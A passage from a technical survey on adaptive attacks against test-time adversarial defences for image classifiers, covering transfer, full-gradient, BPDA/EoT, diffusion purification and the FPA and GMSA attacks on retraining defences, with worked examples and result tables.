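| AutoAttack transferred from the static model | 64.4% | 4.4 to 7.7 points |
| High-confidence PGD transferred from the static model | 59.5% | 0.2 to 2.4 points |

An attacker who ignored DENT did much better than one who ran AutoAttack through it. More access should not make an attacker weaker, so the 78.8% reflects the failure of AutoAttack's search more than the strength of the defence. The high-confidence attack then removed most of the remaining accuracy.

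It is unclear whether DENT's remaining 1.5-point gain on the AWP model is real, because Chen and colleagues measured the static model with AutoAttack and DENT with transferred PGD, and these attacks may miss different images. Attacks that reran DENT's update were no stronger on this model, leaving accuracy between 59.3% and 59.6%. DENT may therefore add a little robustness when batches arrive in natural order, but far less than the original 20 points.

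### Anti-Adversaries and attacks that use only labels

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed the purifier that raises the model's confidence in its own prediction. It works as follows:

1. Classify the incoming image x with the base model f and record the predicted label ŷ.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for ŷ with respect to the pixels.
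3. Move every pixel value by 0.15 in the direction that lowers this loss, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once, then classify the resulting image with f.

Two steps can change a pixel value by up to 0.3, or about 76 levels out of 255, while the attacker may change it by only 8 levels. On a base model trained with AWP, the defence increased robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21%.

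But the defence keeps the decision boundary of the static model f, so both have the same true robust accuracy at every budget, and the 60.53% that AutoAttack found for f is also an upper bound for the defence. Croce and colleagues note that numerical inaccuracies change a label in rare cases, which disappear with a smaller defence step.

A two-class example shows where the extra 18.68 points came from. Let s be the base model's score, which is positive for class A, and suppose the defence pushes it 6 units further from zero.

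| Base score s | Base model's probability of A | Defence's probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.998 |
| −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.002 |

An attacker who lowers s from 0.4 to 0.1 is close to success, but the defence's output has hardly changed. The output stays nearly flat until s crosses zero, then drops abruptly. The flat part gives almost no signal to gradient attacks or to attacks such as Square, the AutoAttack component that relies on output scores. Alfarra and colleagues measured the AWP model's accuracy under Square as 66.2% without the defence and 80.7% with it. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that their defence increases the number of queries needed by SimBA, another score-based attack. SimBA could need more queries even if the decision boundary were unchanged.

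An attacker can avoid the flat output by computing perturbations on f and transferring them to the defence. Using APGD on the cross-entropy loss, Croce and colleagues reduced the accuracy of both the static model and the defence to 63.7%. Alfarra and colleagues had already acknowledged that any perturbation that fools f also fools their defence. They considered this the least realistic setting, because many commercial services reveal only their outputs. They also argued that evaluators should test against the whole range of attackers.

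An attacker without access to f can still get around the defence with a label-only attack, which submits images and reads only the predicted class, not the scores. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) defines the goal of such an attack as finding the smallest perturbation that makes the prediction wrong. Ray-search attacks look for the direction in which a straight line from x reaches a misclassified region in the shortest distance.

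*RayS* (2020) restricts the search to directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. In its simplest form, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start with every pixel value moving up, and find how far the image must travel in that direction before its label changes.
2. Reverse the direction of one pixel value.
3. Check the label at the shortest distance found so far. If it is still correct, discard the reversal.
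4. If the label is wrong, use a binary search to find the new, shorter distance, and keep the reversal.
5. Continue with the next pixel value until the allowed number of queries runs out.

The attack succeeds if the final change to each pixel value is no larger than ε. It doesn't use gradients or confidence scores at any step, so a defence that changes only the model's confidence can't interfere with it.

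Croce and colleagues ran RayS, a label-only attack, with 10,000 queries and measured 66.6% accuracy for both the static model and the defence. This is a weaker estimate of robustness than the 63.7% from transfer, but the scores match, as one would expect if the two models made identical decisions. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks, and had measured 86.0% with and without their defence. Clean accuracy was about 88%, so those attacks had barely worked on either model. Their equal scores meant little, because a comparison with the static model is informative only if the attack substantially lowers that model's accuracy.

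### What a transfer result can establish

A successful transfer attack is direct evidence against the defence, even though the attacker found the perturbation on another model, because the complete defence misclassified the image after its update. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator should check that the error recurs across random draws.

A transfer attack can be enough to refute a claimed improvement if it lowers the defence's robustness to that of its static base model, as happened with SODEF. When a defence keeps the base model's decisions, as Anti-Adversaries does, a strong attack on the base model is also a strong attack on the defence.

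Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, used transfer attacks to test their own defence. The defence guesses the label in a first pass through the base model, then suppresses neurons that are unimportant for that label in a second pass. They recognised that a perturbation that makes the first guess wrong would undo the benefit. Their test combined three attacks on the full defence, including RayS, with six sets of perturbations transferred from the base model, and counted an image as broken if any of the nine succeeded.

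Under AutoAttack, one base model scored 56.17% and a version of the defence built on it scored 59.00%. This gain disappeared under the combined test, where both scored 56.12%. With random noise added to the image before the first pass, the defence scored 57.46%. The surrogate was the base model, which adds no such noise, so the six transferred attacks were made without accounting for it, and the evidence for this remaining gain depends more on the direct attacks. Across three base models, Hedge Defense, SODEF and Anti-Adversaries scored between 0.40 points below and 0.50 points above the base model under the combined test.

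A transfer attack may fail because the defence is robust, or because its updated model has different weaknesses from the surrogate. AID-Purifier, which cleans images with the help of a network that detects attacks, had 56.0% accuracy under transfer. Croce and colleagues attacked it directly and reduced this to 43.8%, below the 49.3% of its static base model. The gap can be much wider if the defence trains a new model for every batch. Chen and colleagues tested one such method, DANN, and measured 60.54% accuracy under transferred PGD and 5.53% under an attack that reran the training.

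## Attacks that take gradients through the test-time update

An attacker who knows the defence can calculate how each pixel affects the final prediction, including through the test-time update, and run PGD or APGD on the whole defence without needing a surrogate. This calculation takes a lot of computation, so evaluators often approximate it. Several published robustness figures were too high because the approximation was poor.

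### Two paths from the input to the loss

Suppose a defence takes one gradient step on its parameters before it predicts. Write H for its label-free loss and η for the step size. The updated parameters are

θ′(x) = θ − η ∂H(θ, x)/∂θ,

and the attacker wants to raise L(θ′(x), x). The input appears twice in this expression, so the gradient has two parts:

dL/dx = ∂L/∂x + (∂L/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂x).

The first part of the gradient, the direct path, holds the updated parameters fixed. The second accounts for how the input changes those parameters through the update. Because the update already contains a derivative of H, computing this second part requires a second derivative: ∂θ′/∂x = −η ∂²H/∂θ∂x.

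A model with one parameter shows how much the second path can matter. Its score is θx, and a positive score means the correct class. At the start, θ = 1 and x = 2. The defence takes one gradient step of size 0.2 on the loss (θx − 1)²/2, which pulls the score towards 1 whatever the label. The derivative of this loss with respect to θ is (θx − 1)x = 2, so θ′ = 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 and the score falls from 2 to 1.2.

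An attacker who freezes θ′ at 0.6 gets a gradient of 0.6 and concludes that he should lower x. But θ′ = 1 − 0.2(x² − x), which has a derivative of −0.6 at x = 2. The true gradient of the score is 0.6 + 2 × (−0.6) = −0.6, so he should raise x instead. With a perturbation budget of 1, the two choices lead to different results:

| Attack | Submitted x | Static model's score | Defence's score |
|---|---|---|---|
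| None | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Transfer from the static model, or frozen θ′ | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Full gradient | 3 | 3 | −0.6 |

Only an attack that uses the full gradient finds the error. The static model is right for every x between 1 and 3, so the update created this weakness.

Longer updates make the gradient harder to use. After K steps, the score in this example is 1 + (x − 1)(1 − 0.2x²)^K.

| Update steps | Score at x = 2 | Full gradient at x = 2 | Score at x = 3 |
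|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.04 | −0.28 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 1.008 | −0.088 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 1.0003 | −0.006 | 0.34 |

The gradient at the clean input is a hundred times smaller after five update steps than after one. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small value does no harm until rounding errors or noise are larger than it. At x = 4 the gradient explodes instead, because every step multiplies the distance from 1 by −2.2. Longer updates also need more memory, because software normally keeps the intermediate values of every step to work backwards from the loss to the input.

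Croce and colleagues handled these difficulties differently for each defence. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control).

| Defence | Earlier figure | Re-tested | Static model | How the attack handled the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | Treated the correction as constant |
| Purifier by Shi and colleagues | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | Averaged gradients over the update's steps |
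| Purifier by Yoon and colleagues | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | Differentiated through every step, with EoT |
| Purifier by Mao and colleagues | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | Used BPDA and EoT |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | Attacked a copy with fewer steps |

The earlier figures come from the original papers, again except for closed-loop control. Its designers claimed 50%, but Croce and colleagues measured the 34.5% when they tried to reproduce that result.

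### Unrolling the update

Full unrolling, the most accurate method, treats the update's steps as extra layers of the network and differentiates through all of them. This is easy for ATLD because its purifier takes a single gradient step. Croce and colleagues broke ATLD with a direct attack, for which they only had to change ATLD's code so that gradients could flow through that step.

Yoon and colleagues' purifier adds random noise to the image, then takes ten steps in the direction given by a denoising network. It averages the classifier's probabilities over ten such runs. Yoon and colleagues tested it with BPDA, as if the purification had no usable gradient. Croce and colleagues pointed out that each step is an ordinary pass through a network, which software can differentiate. Ten steps of APGD with true gradients, each averaged over 200 random draws, reduced the accuracy to 33.7%. In *Robust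 Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found nearly the same accuracy with their own attack, 33.48% with direct gradients, compared with 66.91% with BPDA.

Unrolling becomes difficult when each step runs a large network. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2 GB denoising model that needs up to 25 GB of memory to track only five consecutive steps. A technique called gradient checkpointing avoids most of this cost:

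1. Run the update forwards, saving only the image after each step and the random noise that the step used.
2. Go back to the last step, recompute it from its saved starting image, and calculate the gradient for that step alone.
3. Discard the step's intermediate values, pass the gradient to the step before, and repeat.

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient, because the chain rule needs only one step at a time. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compared it with ordinary backpropagation on a purifier that takes 1,500 steps. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of graphics memory after 150 steps, even with a single small image. Checkpointing completed all 1,500 with constant memory, but took about twice as long per step.

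The attack can still take days because it has to run the whole purifier forwards and backwards for every random draw at every PGD step. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that an attack on 64 images took two days on two A100 GPUs, even though the purifier had only nine steps. The estimated worst-case accuracy after 100 iterations was 14.1%.

### Treating the correction as a constant

When evaluators apply BPDA to a purifier, they usually replace the whole purification with the identity function in the gradient calculation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that the attacker then computes the gradient at the purified image and applies it directly to the original one.

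If the purified image is x + r(x), where r is the correction, this assumes that r stays the same when x changes. Freezing θ′ in the example relies on the same assumption. It is reasonable when the correction is small and changes slowly with x, but it can give the attacker the wrong gradient direction when the correction changes sharply with x.

An attack using a crude gradient succeeded against closed-loop control, which adds a small offset to each layer's output to keep the activations close to patterns learned from training data. Its designers had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the attacker would have to force the offsets to zero and partly because the gradient of the optimisation that sets the offsets was too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues replied that the defence might fail even with nonzero offsets and that an attacker can approximate the gradient.

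Croce and colleagues ran the defence to compute its offsets, held them fixed, and differentiated only the final prediction. Using this gradient in 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 9.5%, compared with 34.5% when the same attack was transferred from the static model. APGD reduced it further to 5.6%. No trained model was public, so they trained their own network for this test. The drop from 34.5% is therefore a fairer comparison than the drop from the 50% originally claimed.

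Attacking Shi and colleagues' purifier required a better approximation. The purifier changes the image so that the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered views of it. It takes five steps at each of eleven budgets and keeps the result with the lowest loss. The reported 51.0% came from transferring a single-step gradient attack. This attack was often stronger than PGD in their tests, which should have warned them that PGD was not working properly.

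Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final purified image. This pushes the whole sequence towards misclassification, so the attack depends less on any one step. After 1,000 iterations, accuracy was 3.7%. The method leaves out how each intermediate image depends on the previous one, so it is still an approximation and can fail if the gradients along the sequence point in different directions.

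*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) uses this averaging to attack its own defence. It suggests that the defence resists the attack partly because its entropy optimisation makes the right gradient direction harder to identify. Hindering the attack's search in this way wouldn't show that the defence is more robust.

An attacker can also train a network to imitate the purifier and use that network's gradient in place of the identity. *Keep It Real* tried this on a diffusion purifier but stopped after 100 images, because producing the training examples and running the experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours.

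### Attacking a shorter version

An attacker who can't afford the full update can differentiate through a version with fewer steps, then submit the perturbation to the complete defence.

Croce and colleagues took gradients through the test-time update to attack Hedge Defense on three robust base models. The defence normally takes 20 steps from a random starting point. They attacked a copy that took only five, using BPDA for the gradient and averaging over four random draws. Against perturbations from the static models alone, Hedge Defense was 2.9 to 9.1 points more accurate than its base model. When they also counted successes from the five-step copy, it ranged from 2.0 points less accurate than its base model to 0.2 points more accurate.

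The shortened copy worked because it made mistakes similar to those of the full defence, but shortened copies don't always do so. In the one-parameter example, the attack found with a one-step update, x = 3, also fools the three-step update but not the two-step or five-step one. The evaluator therefore has to score every perturbation on the complete defence.

### What a direct attack can find that transfer misses

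AID-Purifier uses a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that an image has been attacked. It takes ten gradient steps on the image to lower that probability, then passes the result to the classifier. Croce and colleagues compared transferred perturbations with APGD and BPDA attacks on the full defence, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets.

| Dataset and budget | AID-Purifier, transfer | AID-Purifier, direct | Static model |
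|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.0% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 32.3% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 62.0% | 29.1% | 10.5% |

On the first two datasets, the transfer test suggested an improvement of 7 to 9 points, but the direct attack showed that the purifier had made the classifier about 5 points less robust. Like the update in the one-parameter example, the purifier had weaknesses that its static model did not.

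The designers had tried their own adaptive attack, which combined the classification loss with the discriminator's output. It was no more effective than their ordinary attacks, so including the defence's components in the loss doesn't guarantee a useful gradient.

On SVHN, a longer attack with 1,000 iterations and ten restarts lowered the purifier's accuracy to 25.0%, still well above its base model's 10.5%. But the base model was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can produce a static classifier with more than 40% robust accuracy on this dataset.

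### Diffusion purification

Since 2022, much of the work on these attacks has concerned purifiers built on diffusion models, generative networks trained to remove noise. DiffPure, the best known, adds noise to the image to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise in dozens of small steps. It doesn't minimise a loss on each image, but an attacker still has to take gradients through the same kind of long chain of calculations.

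DiffPure's designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards in time to avoid storing the denoising steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead differentiated through a version of the process that removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps. In their tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the shorter version. They found the same weakness in the adjoint method when they attacked SODEF. *ADBM* (2024), which presents a later diffusion purifier, used checkpointing to obtain the full gradient and measured 45.83% for DiffPure.

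Du and colleagues then compared identity BPDA with exact gradients on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images. Both attacks took 100 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws.

| Purifier | BPDA with EoT | Exact gradient with EoT |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Diffusion model with discrete steps | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model, 1,500 steps | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The energy-based purifier's originally reported accuracy was 54.9%, also measured with BPDA. Du and colleagues retrained it with a smoother activation function to get usable gradients, so the most direct comparison is between 49.80% and 6.08%.

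*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) helps explain why the identity works so badly here. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ₂ distance between attacked images and their clean originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. The purifier makes large changes of its own, so the attacker has little reason to assume that a change in the input produces the same change in the output.

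Exact gradients are also easy to get wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. In one, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Another affected guided purifiers, which steer the denoising by comparing the current image with the original input. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which common software doesn't compute by default.

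MimicDiffusion generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so every path from the input to the loss runs through the guidance. If the software omits the derivatives through the guidance, the attacker has no useful gradient. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and measured 25.78%, even when the defence purified each image 128 times and chose the most common label.

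*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had already used checkpointing with PGD and EoT. When Kassis and colleagues repeated its test of DiffPure with their own code and the same scoring rule, they measured 30.86% accuracy, about 25 points lower than the earlier result. An evaluator should therefore check a checkpointed gradient against ordinary backpropagation on an update short enough to fit in memory.

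### Random updates

When the update is random, a single gradient describes only one of the models the attacker might face. EoT averages over N random draws:

(1/N) Σ ∇L(f(x + δ; ξᵢ), y),

where ξᵢ is the noise in draw i and the gradient is with respect to the pixels. The error in this average shrinks with the square root of N, so 200 draws leave about a third of the error that 20 do. Designers now often include this in their own tests, and one of the two attacks in *ATAC* applies EoT to the defence's whole correction process.

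Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the random seed so that the attack and the test use the same noise. The attack then doesn't need to average gradients over several draws, but the defence loses its private randomness. Croce and colleagues measured 58.4% robust accuracy for Mao and colleagues' purifier using 16 draws per gradient and 56.4% with a fixed seed, so the randomness contributed only about 2 points. They had reduced the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit on one processor, which may have weakened the defence. They also let the attacker change the whole batch, including the images the purifier uses for comparison. But when they gave the purifier separate comparison images that the attacker couldn't see, it was no more robust than the static model, even under transfer attacks.

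For diffusion purifiers, the seed matters much more. Liu and Wei tested one on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Noise in the test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on one fixed draw | A different fixed draw | 77.4% |
| PGD with new noise at each step | New noise | 71.9% |
| PGD with EoT | New noise | 59.3% |
| PGD on one fixed draw | The same draw | 23.7% |

Liu and Wei argue that EoT is really a transfer attack, because it optimises against an average over many noise draws, while the defence uses only one. The EoT perturbation had a correlation of only 0.17 with the one computed for the noise the defence actually used. They treat the 23.7% as the purifier's actual robustness and attribute the rest to hidden gradients.

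This assumes too much if the defender draws new noise after the attack arrives, because the attacker can't know that noise. In that setting, 59.3% is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, though perhaps a loose one. Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack left 35.48% robust accuracy on a similar purifier without knowing the noise in advance, so better optimisation may close much of the gap.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that EoT mixes useful gradients with misleading ones because it averages over all purifications. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients and found little benefit. On DiffPure, it broke only three more images out of 256 than the standard attack, and on a guided purifier it did worse. They also found no consistent benefit from *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds losses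 at intermediate denoising steps to counter vanishing gradients. Most of the problems these specialised methods were meant to fix may therefore have been errors in the gradient.

The scoring rule can change a result as much as the attack does. An image that a randomised defence misclassifies 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being misclassified at least once in ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure's robust accuracy as 17.19% when one failure in ten purifications counted as a break, and 39.45% when they took a majority vote. The first figure is relevant if an attacker can resubmit the same image, for example to a spam filter. The second applies to a defence that uses majority voting, and is close to the 41.76% that Du and colleagues obtained using 50 purifications per image.

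Scoring an attack during its search can also make it look too strong, because the search may stop at the first random purification that happens to result in a misclassification. DiffPure's published accuracy under *DiffAttack* was 46.88%. When Du and colleagues generated perturbations with that attack's code and then scored each one on 50 new purifications, accuracy was 61.57%.

### Current practice

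Some designers now plan for full-gradient tests from the start. *NADD* (2026), a diffusion purifier, uses 38 denoising steps, few enough for an evaluator to compute the complete gradient. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) still tests its defence with identity BPDA and EoT instead of the full gradient, because differentiating through the purifier is too demanding. It also leaves one competing purifier out of the adaptive test. Du and colleagues' results suggest that robustness figures from such tests may be far too high.

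An attack that uses exact gradients can still miss adversarial examples that a longer search would find. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web pages that AI agents use to make decisions. Its attack differentiates through every denoising step with checkpointing and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. On a sample of 20 pages, continuing the attack to 180 iterations and adding an APGD restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 2.5 points and another's by 15.

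The same evaluation raised the budget to 128/255, which is enough to turn any page into a uniform grey rectangle. The two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35%. The test covered only ten pages, and some of the correct decisions could have been guesses. But an attack that can erase the whole page should leave few correct decisions other than guesses, so the search was probably still missing perturbations that work.

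## Attacks that rerun the defender's retraining

Some transductive defences do a full training run for each new set of test images. DANN, for example, trains a new network for 100 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the unlabelled test images, which takes about 78,000 parameter updates. By comparison, the longest purifier that Du and colleagues attacked with exact gradients took 1,500 steps. Differentiating through a full training run would take far more computation, and the gradient would probably vanish or explode over so many updates.

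An attacker who knows the defender's training procedure Γ can run it and attack the resulting model. Chen and colleagues built two attacks on this idea, the fixed point attack (FPA) and the greedy model space attack (GMSA). They tested both on DANN and runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), two defences that had kept most of their accuracy under transfer attacks.

### The bilevel objective

In the one-round game, the attacker maximises L(Γ(U′), V′). If Γ is a training run, it has an objective of its own. Write L_d for the loss that the defender minimises during retraining. The attacker's problem becomes

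maximise L(F*, V′) over all V′ within the budget,

where F* minimises L_d(F, D, U′) over all models F.

This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. To score a single V′, the attacker has to solve the inner problem by training a model.

The defender uses the attacker's images as both training data and test data. Suppose an attacker has trained a model F₁ on one perturbed batch and then finds another batch that fools F₁ on every image. He has learned little, because the defender would train a new model on the second batch instead of using F₁, and that model might classify every image correctly.

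Gradients are of little use here because retraining can involve abrupt choices, such as which stored examples count as nearest to the test image, and because several models may minimise L_d equally well, in which case F* isn't a definite function of U′. Chen and colleagues considered replacing Γ with a differentiable approximation from the theory of neural tangent kernels, which describes how certain networks change during training, but they knew of no version that covers training on unlabelled data. They also judged retraining too complex for BPDA.

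The last obstacle is private randomness, because a batch that fools the attacker's trained model may fail on the defender's.

### The fixed point attack

FPA alternates between attacking a model and retraining it. Chen and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on bilevel problems in deep learning. The attacker starts with the clean labelled batch V, an initial model F₀ (usually the static base model) and a number T:

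1. Set i = 0.
2. Run PGD on Fᵢ to find a perturbed batch Vᵢ′ with a high loss. Remove the labels to get Uᵢ′.
3. Run the defender's update on Uᵢ′ to get the next model, Fᵢ₊₁ = Γ(Uᵢ′).
4. Record the loss of Fᵢ₊₁ on Vᵢ′.
5. If i is less than T, add 1 to i and return to step 2.
6. Submit the batch with the highest recorded loss.

In step 4, the attacker simulates the defender's retraining. Fᵢ₊₁ is the model the defender would train if he received Uᵢ′, apart from differences in randomness, so its loss estimates what the referee would measure.

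With T = 0, the attacker submits the perturbations computed on F₀, which is an ordinary transfer attack. Each further round attacks a model that has already adapted to the previous batch. Ideally, the process converges to a batch that fools the model trained on it, which is the fixed point the attack is named after. But it may not converge, and later rounds can be weaker than earlier ones, so step 6 selects the best round rather than the last.

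A small game shows how FPA can fail. The attacker has three attacks, a, b and c. The table gives the loss each attack causes on three models.

| Model | Attack a | Attack b | Attack c |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₀, before any update | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After training on a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| After training on b | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The defence learns to resist a or b by training on it, but c still causes a loss of 0.5 after any update, even one on c itself. The attacker should therefore submit c.

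FPA never tries it. Against F₀, the strongest attack is a, with a loss of 0.9. The defence trains on a, and the loss falls to 0.1. The strongest attack on the new model is b, with a loss of 0.8, but the loss is again 0.1 once the defence trains on b. The strongest attack is then a again, and the cycle repeats. Every recorded loss is 0.1, however many rounds the attacker runs. A transfer attack also ends with a loss of 0.1, because it stops after choosing a.

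### Attacking a space of models

The attacker could avoid this cycle by looking for a batch that fools many possible versions of the defence. Chen and colleagues write this as a new objective:

maximise, over U′, the minimum over Ū near U′ of L(Γ(Ū), V′).

Here Ū is any batch close to U′, and they call the set of models Γ(Ū) a model space. They propose as a general principle that an effective attack on a transductive defence may need to target such a space instead of a single model.

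U′ counts as close to itself, so the minimum can't be larger than L(Γ(U′), V′). A batch that does well on the new objective therefore does at least as well on the original one. But the attacker gives up any batch that fools only the model trained on exactly that batch. Chen and colleagues accept that such brittle batches may exist, but expect them to be hard to find. Under the new objective, the attacker's batch also doesn't have to stay identical to the one the defender trained on.

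Training a model for every nearby batch is impossible, so GMSA uses the models the attacker has already trained. All of the earlier batches are perturbations of the same clean images within the same budget, so no pixel value differs between any two of them by more than 2ε. GMSA follows the steps of FPA except for step 2, where it attacks all the models from F₀ to Fᵢ together. It comes in two versions:

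- GMSA-AVG maximises the average loss, (1/(i + 1)) Σ L(Fⱼ, V′).
- GMSA-MIN maximises the smallest loss, min over j of L(Fⱼ, V′).

In the small game, GMSA-MIN finds c in its third round:

| Round | Smallest loss of a so far | Of b | Of c | Attack chosen | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | a | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | b | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | c | 0.5 |

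Once the attacker has seen *a* fail on one model and *b* fail on another, neither can win again. The best recorded loss is now 0.5.

GMSA-AVG takes much longer to reach c. In round 2, the average losses are 0.6 for a and 0.5 for both b and c, so it returns to a. It alternates between a and b for eight rounds and reaches c in the ninth at the earliest, because averaging lets a large loss on some models make up for a small loss on others.

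Cross-entropy can make this worse because it has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a probability of e⁻¹⁰ on one model and 0.9 on another. The losses are 10 and about 0.1, which average about 5. A second perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.2 on both models, for a loss of about 1.6 on each. With two classes, the first perturbation fools only one model and the second fools both, but GMSA-AVG selects the first, while GMSA-MIN selects the second.

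GMSA-MIN also has a weakness, because a single unusual model can dominate the search. That model could be F₀, which stays in the collection even if the defender never uses it to make predictions. Neither version was always stronger in the experiments.

GMSA uses a few earlier models in place of the whole model space, so it lacks the guarantee that comes with the full objective. When the attacker designs a new batch, those earlier models don't include the one that will classify it, so the attacker still has to retrain and measure the result.

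### Runtime masking and cleansing

RMC, which dates from 2020, fine-tunes the model on labelled examples that resemble the test image:

1. Before deployment, the defender builds a store of labelled examples. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used the clean training images and four times as many adversarial examples, or 250,000 images in total.
2. When a test image arrives, the defence computes its features in the network's second-to-last layer and finds the 1,024 stored examples with the closest features.
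3. It fine-tunes the current model on these neighbours, using their labels.
4. It classifies the test image with the updated model and keeps that model for the next image.

The neighbours' labels stand in for the test image's missing label. This works if the attacked image's features still lie among those of examples from its true class. If the perturbation has moved them among those of another class, the fine-tuning trains the model on the wrong label.

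Chen and colleagues attacked sequences of 1,000 test images. RMC carries its model forward from one image to the next, so the attacker simulated the updates with his own random numbers and started each attack from the model his simulation had produced after the previous image. He never saw the defender's actual model after the first image. For each image, he ran ten rounds of FPA or GMSA (T = 9). The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST (handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1) and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy.

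| Dataset and base model | Static model, AutoAttack | RMC, transferred AutoAttack | RMC, transferred PGD | RMC, FPA | RMC, GMSA-AVG | RMC, GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normally trained | 0.0% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 87.7% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, normally trained | 0.0% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
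| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 44.3% | 77.9% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 42.5% | 39.6% |

With the normally trained CIFAR-10 model, RMC classified 93.1% of clean images correctly but 97.6% of images attacked with transferred PGD. This is a warning sign, because an attacker may always submit the clean images, so true robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy. The transferred perturbations were helping the defence. A likely reason is that RMC's store is full of adversarial examples made with PGD, so a new PGD perturbation made the test image resemble stored examples with the right label.

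Running the defender's update, as FPA does, was enough to break RMC. FPA lowered the normally trained model's CIFAR-10 score to 8.5%, and GMSA lowered it by only another half a percentage point.

RMC reduced robustness when the base model was adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 39.6% under GMSA-MIN, compared with 44.3% for the static model under AutoAttack. This comparison favours RMC, because AutoAttack is a stronger test of a static model than PGD, under which Chen and colleagues measured the same model at 46.8% in an earlier paper. Over five repetitions with different random seeds, accuracy averaged 39.0% for RMC under GMSA-MIN and 43.6% for the static model, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.3 points. On MNIST, RMC lowered accuracy under attack by close to 30 points.

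RMC did raise the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 83.2% to 90.9%. One explanation for both changes is that the stored adversarial examples fooled the model the defender made them for, but may no longer be difficult after some fine-tuning. Training on them would then do little to preserve robustness.

A variant called RMC+ regenerates the store with the current model before each new image. Chen and colleagues tested it in a game that favours the attacker. The attacker first sends 100 perturbed images, then attacks the next image with full knowledge of the model as updated on those 100. The PGD-skip attack targets that model without accounting for the next update.

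| Defence and CIFAR-10 base model | PGD-skip | FPA | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, normally trained | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RMC+, normally trained | 75.1% | 60.7% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| RMC, adversarially trained | 34.8% | 33.1% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| RMC+, adversarially trained | 81.5% | 71.7% | 37.3% | 23.5% |

Under PGD-skip and FPA, regenerating the store seemed to solve the problem. An evaluator who stopped at FPA would have reported 71.7% accuracy for RMC+ on the adversarially trained model, well above the static model's 46.8%. GMSA-MIN reduced RMC+'s accuracy to 23.5%, about half the static model's figure. Against RMC+, the attacker needed the whole collection of models, because a perturbation that fooled the latest one rarely worked after the next update.

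### Domain-adversarial retraining

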